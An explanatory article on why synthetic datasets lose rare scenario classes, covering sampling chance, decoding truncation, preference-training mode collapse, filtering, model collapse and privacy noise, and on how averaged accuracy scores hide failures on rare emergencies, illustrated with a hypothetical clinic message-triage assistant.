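# Missing rare cases in synthetic datasets: why averages hide them and how to measure scenario coverage

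## What it means for a synthetic dataset to cover rare cases

A synthetic dataset contains data produced by a generator, whereas an ordinary dataset records things that happened. The generator can be a model, a simulator or a set of rules. For example, a language model might write customer complaints, or a driving simulator might render wet roads at night. The idea goes back at least to the 1970s. Large off-the-shelf models have since made synthetic data so cheap that developers now use it at nearly every stage of building an AI system, as Kapania, Ballard and colleagues found in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), an interview study with 29 practitioners and responsible-AI experts.

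Official definitions of synthetic data tend to focus on its resemblance to real data. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 glossary of AI terms describes it as artificially created data that generally aim to represent the structure, properties and relationships of real patient data. *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), from the Synthetic Data Expert Group convened by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, similarly describes artificial data that replicate the statistical properties of real data and leave out private information. A dataset can meet either description and still contain no examples of a situation that occurs in the world. Somebody will probably notice the gap if the situation is common, but it can last if the situation is rare, and rare situations include many of those in which an error does most harm.

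### What a missing class does in each use

People use synthetic data mainly to train systems, to test them, and to replace private records. Missing the same rare cases causes different harm in each use.

A system trained on synthetic examples has to extrapolate when it meets a kind of case that was missing from them, and sometimes that works. Recorded data have this problem too. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a review of models that learn to predict traffic, notes that collisions, near-misses and extreme cut-ins are so rare in real driving logs that models fitted to ordinary driving can fail when one occurs. Developers often add synthetic data to fix this.

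When rare cases are missing from test data, the system's makers get a distorted view of it, though the system itself is unchanged. One expert interviewed by Kapania and colleagues was wary of any synthetic test data because the results may give a misleading sense of confidence if the test cases do not adequately reflect minority groups. Some practitioners in the same study used the same or similar models to generate both their training data and their test data. A class that the generator rarely produces can then be missing from both, in which case the test cannot show that the training data lacked it.

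Organisations also share synthetic records in place of real ones that they must keep private. The World Economic Forum's *Synthetic Data* (2025) gives official statistics as an example. If the generator leaves out an unusual combination of diagnoses, a researcher who counts the patients with that combination will find none, and may wrongly conclude that there are none in the population. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the removal of such false zeros, which can confound later analyses and fairness audits, among the benefits of restoring very rare categories. However, a practitioner in the interview study pointed out that synthetic data about small populations may identify the people in them, so an organisation might have good reason to deliberately include fewer rare cases.

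### Scenario classes, the tail and coverage

Measuring what a dataset is missing requires a unit to count, and a convenient one is the scenario class, a set of situations that call for the same correct behaviour and are counted together. For example, "a car cuts in close ahead on a motorway" is a scenario class that includes thousands of cut-ins, at different speeds and in different weather, all of which call for braking. Safety engineers working on automated driving already count in roughly this way. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) measures coverage over sets of scenarios instead of over ranges of speed or distance within one scenario, so engineers can list the scenarios that could occur but that no test drive recorded.

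The definition doesn't specify how narrow each class of cases should be. There is reason to count strokes and severe allergic reactions separately, even though both need an immediate response and could form a single class. Patients describe them in quite different words, and a system may recognise one and miss the other.

A scenario class doesn't have to match anything inside the generator. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that people call a subgroup: a component of a fitted model, a rare peak in the distribution of the data, and a group that experts define by outside criteria. These may coincide, but a generator can reproduce every peak and still misrepresent a clinically defined group. Scenario classes are expert-defined, because correct behaviour depends on medicine or traffic law and can't be inferred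 from the distribution of the data.

The tail consists of the scenario classes that are each rare in real use, meaning that each contains a small share of real cases. Rarity is separate from consequence, which is how much harm an error in a class does. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, make the same distinction by defining risk as a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, instead defines extreme events as both rare and high-impact. The distinction is useful because many rare classes are harmless (a patient who wants a doctor's letter for a ski-pass refund), and losing them from a dataset matters little.

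A synthetic dataset needs to include some rare cases because errors in them do so much harm. Suppose a class makes up one case in a thousand, and an error in it does a thousand times the harm of an ordinary error. If the system errs equally often on all classes, that class alone accounts for slightly more expected harm than the other 99.9% of cases combined, since 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 and 0.999 × 1 = 0.999.

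Coverage is the share of the relevant scenario classes, or of the real cases, that a dataset represents. The figure means little without its denominator. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) describes an experiment that collected more than 200,000 scenarios, in 10 categories, from a set of recorded driving data called HighD, and that could reach 100% coverage under certain conditions. That is 100% of what the recordings contain. Whether the recordings contain everything relevant that happens on roads is a question of completeness, which the paper leaves to future work. (Kaplan and Garrick had already extended their definition of risk to take in completeness.)

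A tail-coverage failure occurs when rare scenario classes are missing or nearly missing from a dataset that people take to be comprehensive. If the makers offer a dataset as a sample of everyday cases and users treat it that way, it does not have a tail-coverage failure, no matter how many rare classes it lacks.

### Realism, proportion and presence

Calling a synthetic dataset "representative" can mean that every item in it looks real (realism), that common and rare cases appear in the right proportions (proportion), or that every relevant class appears at all (presence). Suppose that at a hypothetical airport 60% of days are dry, 39% are rainy, 0.9% bring snow and 0.1% bring volcanic ash, which closes the runway. A generator produces 1,000 synthetic days: 601 dry, 390 rainy, 9 snowy and none with ash. A meteorologist finds each day plausible, so the dataset has realism. No type of day is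 off by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so its proportions are nearly right. It lacks presence because it has no ash days. Its coverage is 75% when measured by the share of classes included, and 99.9% when measured by the share of real days those classes account for.

Even a generator that produces every case at exactly the right rate can miss a rare one. A dataset of 1,000 independent draws from it would contain no ash about 37% of the time.

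The best evidence that realism can improve while variety shrinks comes from images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model generated pictures of 200 object classes, and classifiers trained only on those pictures were tested on real photographs. The newer models followed their prompts better and made better-looking images, but their images were worse training data when the prompt gave only the class name. The paper measured coverage as the share of real images with at least one generated image close by, and higher coverage went with better accuracy on real photographs. Classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the synthetic images comparatively well, which suggests that the individual pictures were realistic enough. Lost variety is only part of the explanation, since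 fine texture also got worse. Every dataset contained all 200 classes, so counting class names would not have revealed the loss of variation within them.

Broad coverage also doesn't guarantee realistic items. For this reason, *Scenario Augmentation for Rare Financial Events via Multimodal Latent Diffusion* (2026) reports separate measures for the realism and the spread of its synthetic market data. *SynAE* (2026), a framework for judging synthetic test data for AI agents that call software tools, includes a generation method that blanks out parts of existing examples and fills them in again. Blanking out more made the data more diverse but less faithful to the original on nearly every measure. Duplicating examples reduced both diversity and faithfulness.

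People most easily confuse proportion with presence, perhaps because "representative" can mean either. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) distinguishes the word's meanings, building on a 1979 survey by the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller. A "miniature" keeps each group at its share of the population. "Coverage", in the paper's strict sense, requires at least one item from each relevant part of the population, in any proportions, which the paper compares to Noah's Ark. Of 108 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to the miniature. According to the paper, designers of synthetic data often try to match the real distribution, although they can aim for balance instead.

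They also tested how the choice of sample affects predictions. From Californian census records they drew samples of 31,306 people, some proportional and some deliberately spread over the whole range of people, and fitted models to predict income. The proportional sample gave almost the same average error as the full training data, which were five times larger (0.7915 against 0.7912). A sample that favoured unusual people had a higher error, 0.8321, but it reduced a measure of disparity in predictions between White people (62.2% of the data) and Native Americans (0.9%) from 0.2401 to 0.1637. The measure reflects how far predictions differ between groups, so a smaller value doesn't necessarily mean more accurate predictions for the small group. Still, the experiment suggests that neither kind of sample is better for every purpose. A proportional sample suits estimating average income, but checking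 whether a system ever mishandles a particular emergency requires more examples of that emergency than its natural share would supply.

A dataset can often cover rare cases and still reflect the population's proportions, because weights can restore those proportions afterwards. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study of suicide attempts in the United States that oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, then weighted the data to match the population. However, weighting cannot restore a class that has no items in the dataset.

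Current practice mostly checks for realism. The practitioners in the interview study wanted their synthetic data to be diverse and natural-looking, and most often checked for this by what several called "eyeballing", which is a reasonable way to catch strange items but not missing ones. Many measured diversity by counting non-duplicates, but a thousand differently worded messages about a cough would all pass that test while covering only one scenario class. Automated driving has a longer tradition of thinking about scenarios, but *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* reports that even this field lacks standard protocols for measuring how well synthetic data cover the long tail.

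### An invented example: sorting patients' messages

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an assistant reads the messages patients send to a clinic and sorts them by urgency. The messages fall into 20 scenario classes. Fifteen are common (repeat prescriptions, coughs, questions about test results) and together make up 99.5% of real traffic. The other five are emergencies that make up 0.1% each: stroke, heart attack, severe allergic reaction, overdose, and sepsis, which is a life-threatening reaction to infection. To test the assistant, its developers have a language model write 10,000 messages.

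| Scenario class | Share of real messages | Count in an exactly proportional set | Count in the synthetic test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 common classes, together | 99.5% | 9,950 | 9,985 |
| Stroke | 0.1% | 10 | 5 |
| Heart attack | 0.1% | 10 | 5 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 0.1% | 10 | 5 |
| Overdose | 0.1% | 10 | 0 |
| Sepsis | 0.1% | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Three of the emergencies have half the messages they should have, and overdose and sepsis have none. A nurse who reads through the messages finds nothing odd, and the common classes make up 99.85% of the set instead of 99.5%, a difference few people would worry about. The developers could also have missed the gaps if they had used a single "emergency" class, because the same 10,000 messages would then cover every class on the list.

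Suppose the assistant sorts 97% of common messages correctly but only 20% of emergencies. If the test set has 15 emergencies among 10,000 messages, the assistant's average score will still be very close to 97%.

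## How generators lose rare cases

Most synthetic datasets start from a sample of real data. A generator learns from the sample and produces new items, a filter discards some of them, and other generators may later learn from the rest. Rare cases can drop out at every step. A class that disappears early usually stays missing, because later steps mostly work with the output of earlier ones.

### Too few source examples

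A rare class can be missing from the source data before any generator runs. If the class makes up a share p of real cases, the chance that n independent random draws include none of it is (1 − p)^n. Suppose one in a thousand messages to a clinic describes an overdose, and the clinic collects 2,000 messages as source material. The chance that the sample contains no overdose is 0.999^2,000, or about 13.5%. If five kinds of emergency are each this rare, the chance that at least one is missing is about one half. The clinic would need about 3,000 messages to have a 95% chance of including a particular kind, and about 4,600 to have a 95% chance of including all five.

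These figures assume independent draws. Real data often come in clumps, such as one month's messages or one city's roads, which can make the chance of missing a class considerably higher.

A generator that learns only from the 2,000 messages can't learn about a class missing from them, however many messages it writes. Even a class that is in the sample can be lost when the generator produces new messages. Suppose the generator copies the sample's proportions perfectly and writes 2,000 new messages. The sample had two overdoses on average, but sometimes only one or none, and the number in the synthetic set varies randomly around the sample's number. The chance that the synthetic set contains no overdose is about 28%, twice the chance for the real sample.

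When counts are this small, exact calculations predict the loss of rare cases better than approximations do. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, simulated six rounds of copying under 2,178 combinations of settings and predicted how often a rare class would fall below half its proper share. Predictions from exact counts were off by an average of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 1.85 for predictions from the usual bell-curve approximation.

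How much this matters depends on the generator. A model fitted from scratch to a few thousand patient records learns only from those records. A large language model is trained on text that mentions overdoses many times, so if the messages it generates never mention one, the cause is probably a later step.

### Fitting the average

Fitting a generator usually means adjusting it until it assigns high probability on average to the source examples. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) point out in *Privacy Is a Claim, Not a Property of Synthetic Data* that this objective favours accurate modelling of dense regions of the data and gives limited support to sparse ones.

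Training puts only weak pressure on a model to get a rare class right. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each example. Suppose a class has a true share of 0.001 and the model produces it at a tenth of that rate. This lowers the score by 0.001 × ln 10, or about 0.0023, but spreading the freed probability over everything else raises it by about 0.0009, for a net loss of 0.0014. The model could offset that loss by predicting the wording of ordinary messages slightly better, so that each became about 0.14% more probable. If the model has limited capacity or training time, almost any improvement on coughs and repeat prescriptions raises the score more than getting overdoses right.

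Fitting alone tends to leave a rare class underrepresented or poorly modeled, but later steps can then remove it completely. Fitting doesn't do this itself because a model that assigned zero probability to a training example would get an infinitely bad score. With unlimited data and capacity, the model that reproduced every class's share exactly would get the best possible score.

### Cutting off unlikely words

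A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampling rule picks one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 90%. Both rules set the probability of every other token to zero and scale up the rest. Developers use these rules because the long list of improbable tokens contains most of the ones that would turn the text into nonsense.

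Suppose a model is writing a patient's message and has written "Since this morning I've had a". The probabilities below are invented. The last column shows a third common setting, temperature, which raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and then rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares each probability before rescaling.

| Next word | Model's probability | Top-k, k = 3 | Top-p, 90% | Temperature 0.5 |
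|---|---|---|---|---|
| cough | 46% | 52.9% | 48.4% | 67.9% |
| headache | 27% | 31.0% | 28.4% | 23.4% |
| fever | 14% | 16.1% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| rash | 8% | 0 | 8.4% | 2.1% |
| drooping (face) | 3% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |
| swollen (tongue) | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |

A drooping face is a sign of stroke, and a swollen tongue can be a sign of a severe allergic reaction. Under top-k or top-p sampling, the generator can never produce either one after these words. Generating more messages doesn't help. If each message has probability p of including a symptom, the chance that n messages all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which is always 1 when p is zero. A low temperature makes the drooping face ten times rarer, but a big enough dataset would still contain some examples.

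The model could still describe a stroke in different words ("My husband can't lift his arm"). But the cut applies at every word, so a message that needs several unlikely words can be blocked at any of them.

Lingo and Chhajer (2026), two researchers at Honda, doubt that developers can restore rare classes just by loosening these settings. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, they argue that temperature and top-p vary the wording of a model's output but leave the underlying ideas much the same. They couldn't test this on their main model, GPT-5-mini, because its interface offered neither setting. To measure repetition, they asked the model for five exam questions, cleared the conversation, and repeated this 200 times. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. For ideas about sustainable packaging, the figure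 was 4%. Every request started from the same blank state, so the model itself can't have been getting worse. The 34% is therefore better read as a measure of how narrow its range of exam questions was from the start than as the progressive loss of diversity the paper describes.

### Preference training and mode collapse

After fitting a language model to text, developers usually train it further on preferences. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and the training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. This makes the model more useful, but often more repetitive. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines mode collapse as a model's outputs being more alike than the answers real people in the target population would give, and explains how preferences can cause it.

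In theory, ideal preference training gives each answer a new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The reward is learned from people's comparisons of answers, and these people seem to have a typicality bias. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *Verbalized Sampling*, which found that annotators tend to favour answers that a model already considers likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose this bias adds α times the logarithm of the old probability to the reward. Then the new probability is proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, which has the same effect as temperature 0.5 in the table, where the probability of a drooping face fell from 3% to 0.3%. So a mild preference for typical answers can make a rare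 class ten times rarer, even if annotators never prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't fix this, because the bias is in the preferences themselves.

The measured effects can be much larger than tenfold. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts where they should have chosen evenly among several. On some prompts, the most likely option scored more than 14 points higher than any other on the logarithmic scale that models use internally, or odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about a thousand to one.

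Annotators' preferences may not always cause the loss of diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark produced answers that all meant the same thing. However, most TruthfulQA questions have a correct answer, so users would want the answers to those questions to agree. The same paper cites a case unrelated to annotators' preferences, in which Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Skobelev and colleagues list further mixed results. In one study, preference training reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference in instruction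 following. In another, some model families lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning instead.

Verbalized sampling, the remedy named in the 2025 paper's title, uses the fact that models can often describe a distribution better than they can draw from it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then drawing one according to those probabilities. This needs no extra training. However, it can only produce a rare class if the model lists it, and a list of five jokes or five patients is unlikely to include something that happens once in a thousand cases.

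On current evidence, adding a second model seems likely to fill some of the first one's gaps, but it would be unwise to assume that the two models' gaps are independent. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models are strikingly alike in open-ended writing, which would make a mixture of models less useful than it looks. Its main example was that models' metaphors for time fell into just two clusters, but a re-analysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), contradicted this. The original paper had also compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, and any two answers to the same prompt will be somewhat alike. Some similarity remained after a fairer comparison, and changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

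There is also good evidence that fine-tuning can undo mode collapse. In September 2026 Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-following models on real people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They measured diversity by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people are, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on only a small amount of data could reduce diversity. The model that began closest to human diversity became less varied at first, reaching a ratio of 2.22 on one survey, and then recovered. In a separate experiment with computer programs,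 two of the models began more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning brought them down towards the human level. So mode collapse depends on the model and the population it is supposed to imitate, and is not inherent in language models.

The experiment can't show whether this holds for rare cases, because the chance that two answers coincide is a sum of squared probabilities, and squaring makes small probabilities negligible. Suppose people answer a question 60% one way, 39.9% another way and 0.1% a third way. If a model never gives the third answer and scales up the others, the ratio is 1.002, which is nearly perfect. The paper's theory shows that a model whose overall fit approaches that of the true distribution must also approach the right diversity. But as the arithmetic of average likelihood showed, a model can get very close to the best possible fit while nearly ignoring a rare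 class. The real data may also contain too few rare examples. A sample of 3,000 contains, on average, three from a class with a share of 0.001, and about 5% of such samples contain none. According to the paper, getting enough coverage of the target is hard when data are limited.

### Filters that discard odd items

Developers rarely use everything a generator produces. They score the items for quality and keep only the best. Much of what they discard is bad, but a filter can also reject rare items, because they differ from typical data just as faulty ones do. Selection bias arises when the score rewards resemblance to a reference set that lacks part of the real range. For example, if a clinic's real messages happen to include no overdoses, a filter that compares synthetic messages with them will tend to reject the overdose messages that a language model correctly produced. The filtered dataset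 then has the same gap as the source data.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a setting meant to resemble hospitals or banks that can't pool their data. In its mathematical model, a generator produces items from a bell curve, a filter keeps the fraction closest to a local ideal, and the kept items join a growing pool on which the next generator trains. The growing pool keeps the spread of the data stable when there is no filter, but with the filter the average moves to the local ideal and the spread shrinks towards zero, quickly at first and then slowly.

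They then ran ten rounds with real image generators, keeping a quarter of the generated images in each round. The filter's reference set was a skewed subset of the real images. They measured recall, which is roughly the share of real images that lie close to some generated image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, random selection ended with a recall of 0.48, while three established selection methods reached 0.35, 0.40 and 0.47. When the reference set contained only aeroplanes, images of other classes became rarer.

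On the other two image collections, the same three methods did at least as well as random selection. On STL-10, which also contains photographs of objects, they matched it or did a little better (0.53 to 0.58, against 0.53). On a collection of faces they did much better (0.46 to 0.51, against 0.28), perhaps because even a biased sample of faces contains most of what faces have in common. When each party's reference set was a fair sample of the whole, selection reduced collapse. The best results, with recall between 0.58 and 0.71, came from a reference that the ten parties computed jointly without exchanging their raw images. Filtering seems safe for rare classes only to the extent that someone has already checked that the reference set includes them.

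In *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) warn that tools for detecting synthetic text may be biased against uncommon uses of language, so filtering with them may remove authentic writing by small communities and leave generated text in place. Their position paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

Some filters are instead designed to favor rare outputs. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called DivPO that selects answers that are both good and rare for preference training. Lingo and Chhajer had their model estimate how likely another model would be to suggest the same idea, and discarded anything at 10% or above, such as a "smart water bottle". Together with a check for near-duplicates and prompts that changed from batch to batch, this filter cut late repetition from 5.6% to zero. But it selects for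 ideas that seem surprising, and a stroke isn't a surprising thing for a patient to report. A class can be rare in a clinic's post and still be among the first things a model produces when asked for emergencies, so a novelty filter would discard it.

### Training on generated data

When one generator's output becomes the next one's training data, these losses can repeat and compound. The resulting deterioration is called model collapse. It differs from mode collapse, which can affect a single model that has never seen synthetic data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea of model collapse in a 2023 preprint and published it in *Nature* in 2024. Ott's *Context Collapse* (2025) summarises the sequence they and others observed, in which models first under-represent rare patterns while their average performance looks stable, and only later narrow their whole range of output.

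Chance alone can produce this. In the clinic example, the original 2,000 messages had a 13.5% chance of containing no overdoses, and the first perfect copy had a 28% chance. After five rounds of copying, the chance is about 58%, and after ten it is about 73%. The number of overdoses can rise or fall from round to round, but once it reaches zero it stays there.

Something similar happens to continuous data. Suppose a program fits a bell curve to n numbers, draws n new numbers from the curve, fits again, and so on. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. But a 20% fall followed by a 20% rise leaves a 4% loss, and for the same reason the typical variance shrinks by a fraction of about 1/n per round. Qiao and colleagues restate the proof that the variance eventually reaches zero, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly treats the process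 as a random walk that loses information at every step. The tails disappear long before the middle. If the standard deviation falls by 20%, the share of numbers more than three original standard deviations from the centre falls about fifteenfold, from 0.27% to about 0.018%.

The most detailed measurements come from medicine. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on real chest X-ray reports and had it write new ones. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the synthetic reports, and continued this way for four generations. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had vanished from the sampled reports, while pneumonia and other common findings remained. A similar experiment used 790 mixed clinical notes. The real notes contained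 656 different medical terms, the first synthetic generation 464 and the fourth 222. Nearly half of the total loss came in the first generation, so even a model fine-tuned only on real notes can produce a dataset that lacks many of their medical terms.

The same paper's results on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) are hard to reconcile. Its summary lists pneumothorax among the findings that vanish, but in one experiment the share of X-rays that the model labelled with it rose from 34% to 95%. Elsewhere in the paper, the model's ability to detect it fell from 82% to 30%. The results on masses and fractures don't have this problem, but they also come from a deliberately harsh design in which each generation used no real reports.

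Jarvis and colleagues consider model collapse a serious threat to languages with little data, but accept that the most catastrophic results often come from experiments that unrealistically replace all the data in each round. Later researchers have mostly studied what happens when some real data stay in the mix. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved for a simple statistical model of language that collapse is unavoidable with synthetic data alone, and estimated how much synthetic data a mixture can contain before collapse sets in. Keeping all earlier data also prevents collapse in the bell-curve example, which Kazdan and colleagues analysed in a result restated by Qiao and colleagues. With 100 numbers per round, the variance settles on average at about 98% of its original value instead of falling to zero. Ott likewise concludes that collapse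 occurs unless the data grow fast enough or developers retain them.

He and colleagues also tested mixtures of real and synthetic reports. They measured how poorly each fourth-generation model predicted real reports, using a score called perplexity. Lower is better, and the original model scored about 5. The score was 211.5 with no real data, 8.2 with 25% real data and 6.2 with 75%, so most of the improvement came from the first 25%. Producing five times as many synthetic reports gave a worse score, 346.6. The team also tried a filter that kept the synthetic reports closest to the real ones but favoured the most unusual real reports. At 25% real data, the filter raised the output's vocabulary from 43 words to 93, but the original reports used thousands, so prediction scores can evidently recover without variety recovering too.

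In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a similar result for classes. They trained image generators repeatedly on mixtures of fresh real images, synthetic images and synthetic images with added noise. The real images came from Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small clothing images. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, so a count of bags would not have shown that the most typical ones had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed other items into the "bag" category and made the actual bags look less typical.

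Bags were hardly rare in that experiment, but a simpler one, with points on a plane instead of pictures, included a class with a 5% share. Each round had 128 training examples, 40 of them fresh and real. After six rounds, the core of the rare class had fallen below half its proper share in about 26% of runs when every synthetic point received moderate noise. The figure was about 52% when a quarter of the points received stronger noise with the same overall variance. The training sets were far smaller than those of commercial generators and the noise was added deliberately, so these percentages won't apply to commercial generators. But the experiment shows that a steady supply of real data can prevent general collapse without guaranteeing that a particular rare class survives.

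### Protecting privacy

Organisations that release synthetic records in place of private ones may leave out rare cases on purpose, because an unusual record can identify a single patient. Zhao and colleagues argue that synthetic data redistribute privacy risk instead of eliminating it, leaving rare or atypical records disproportionately exposed.

Differential privacy is the standard formal protection. In its simplest form, it guarantees that adding or removing one person's record multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. Suppose only one patient in the source data has a certain combination of diagnoses, and that without that patient the generator would produce the combination in one of every million datasets. With the patient included, it can produce the combination in at most about 2.7 of every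 million. The guarantee therefore prevents the generator from faithfully reproducing a class that consists of a single person. Better engineering can't remove this conflict, but the conflict eases as the class grows.

For somewhat larger classes, the damage comes from noise. A simple way to publish private counts is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 that is about 10, which makes no practical difference to a count of 9,950 ordinary messages but can easily erase or double a count of 10 strokes. Private training of neural networks has a similar weakness, because it limits the influence of each example and adds noise to the total. *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact* (2023) cites a 2019 study by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov that found such training harms certain subgroups.

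The measured losses vary a lot between generators. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) trained classifiers on synthetic versions of US census survey data and compared their accuracy on real people with that of classifiers trained on the real data. With a generator called AIM at ε = 1, accuracy fell by 1.33 percentage points for White men, 1.25 for Black men and 0.77 for Black women, so the smaller groups did no worse. AIM's overall loss was 1.21 points at ε = 1 and 0.83 with no privacy protection, which suggests that most of the loss came from the synthesis itself. Another private generator at ε = 1 had much larger losses. Accuracy fell by 7.38 points for White men and 12.71 for Black men when it was fitted to each group separately, and by 7.18 and 6.10 when it was fitted to everybody together. An older study, *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021), similarly found that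 differential privacy can either narrow or widen the gap in size between large and small classes, depending on the generator. All of these groups are much larger than a class with a share of one in a thousand, so these results probably understate the losses for rare cases.

Even when a generator with differential privacy loses rare details, it can still leak information about the people concerned. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) measured this leakage in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* by attacking synthetic text from three generators. The attacker had to tell whether a given real record had been in the source data, where a score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect success. For high-risk records, the best attacks scored 0.79 to 0.83 without differential privacy and 0.55 to 0.65 with it, a substantial improvement in protection. But differential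 privacy removed less of the leakage for atypical records than for randomly chosen ones, and a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of what remained. Those records differed between generators, and nothing in the records themselves predicted which they would be, so a data holder can't simply delete the few risky records in advance and keep the other rare ones.

Developers who need test data can sometimes avoid the conflict. A doctor can describe an overdose from general medical knowledge, and developers can plan synthetic cases from a written list of such scenarios without using any patient's record. This doesn't work for a researcher who wants to know how many patients actually had an overdose. An organisation that suppresses rare records to protect privacy should say which kinds it has suppressed.

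## How averages hide the loss

A test set that has lost its rare cases can still produce a reassuring score, because of how an average is built. Accuracy, the share of items that a system gets right, is a sum of class accuracies weighted by class share:

A = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₖaₖ

Here pᵢ is the share of test items that belong to class i, and aᵢ is the system's accuracy on that class. If accuracy on one class falls from 100% to 0% and nothing else changes, overall accuracy A falls by that class's share, which is the most that class can change it. For a class that makes up one item in a thousand, the maximum is 0.1 percentage points.

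The assistant that sorts patients' messages gets 97% of common messages and 20% of emergencies right. On the synthetic test set it scores 0.9985 × 97% + 0.0015 × 20%, or about 96.9%. On real traffic, where emergencies are more frequent, it scores 0.995 × 97% + 0.005 × 20%, or about 96.6%. The synthetic score is slightly too high, but nobody would suspect from either score that the assistant misses four emergencies in five. Catching all 15 emergencies in the synthetic test set would raise its score by only 0.12 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves a score like this by about 0.17 points from one set of 10,000 messages to the next.

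Accuracy treats every error as equally bad. Each class can instead have a severity weight sᵢ, which is how bad an error in that class is relative to an ordinary error. The expected harm per message is then the sum of pᵢ × sᵢ × (1 − aᵢ) over all classes. If a missed emergency has a weight of 1,000 and an ordinary error has a weight of 1, common messages contribute 0.995 × 0.03 × 1, or about 0.03. Emergencies contribute 0.005 × 0.8 × 1,000, or 4.0, which is more than 99% of the total.

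The difference matters most when developers use the score to choose between versions. Suppose two versions could replace the current assistant. Version A handles common messages slightly better than the current assistant but misses every emergency, while version B handles common messages no better but catches every emergency.

| Version | Common messages right | Emergencies right | Score on synthetic set | Score on real traffic | Cost per real message |
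|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 97.0% | 20% | 96.9% | 96.6% | 4.03 |
| A | 97.5% | 0% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 5.02 |
| B | 97.0% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.03 |

On real traffic, A and B have nearly the same accuracy, although A's errors do more than 150 times as much harm. A scores higher on the synthetic set, so developers who trust that score will replace B, the current assistant, with the more dangerous A.

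### Classes with a small weight

An early and influential demonstration came from medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used "hidden stratification" to mean that one label covers several distinct kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately. They looked for these kinds in three ways: a radiologist labelled them in advance, a radiologist looked for patterns in a model's mistakes, or a clustering algorithm grouped similar images.

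A model that detected hip fractures found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test data. Breaking the results down by the advance labels showed that it found only 91.1% of cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of visually subtle fractures. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the cases, but the percentages imply that they accounted for about seven of the model's roughly twelve misses.

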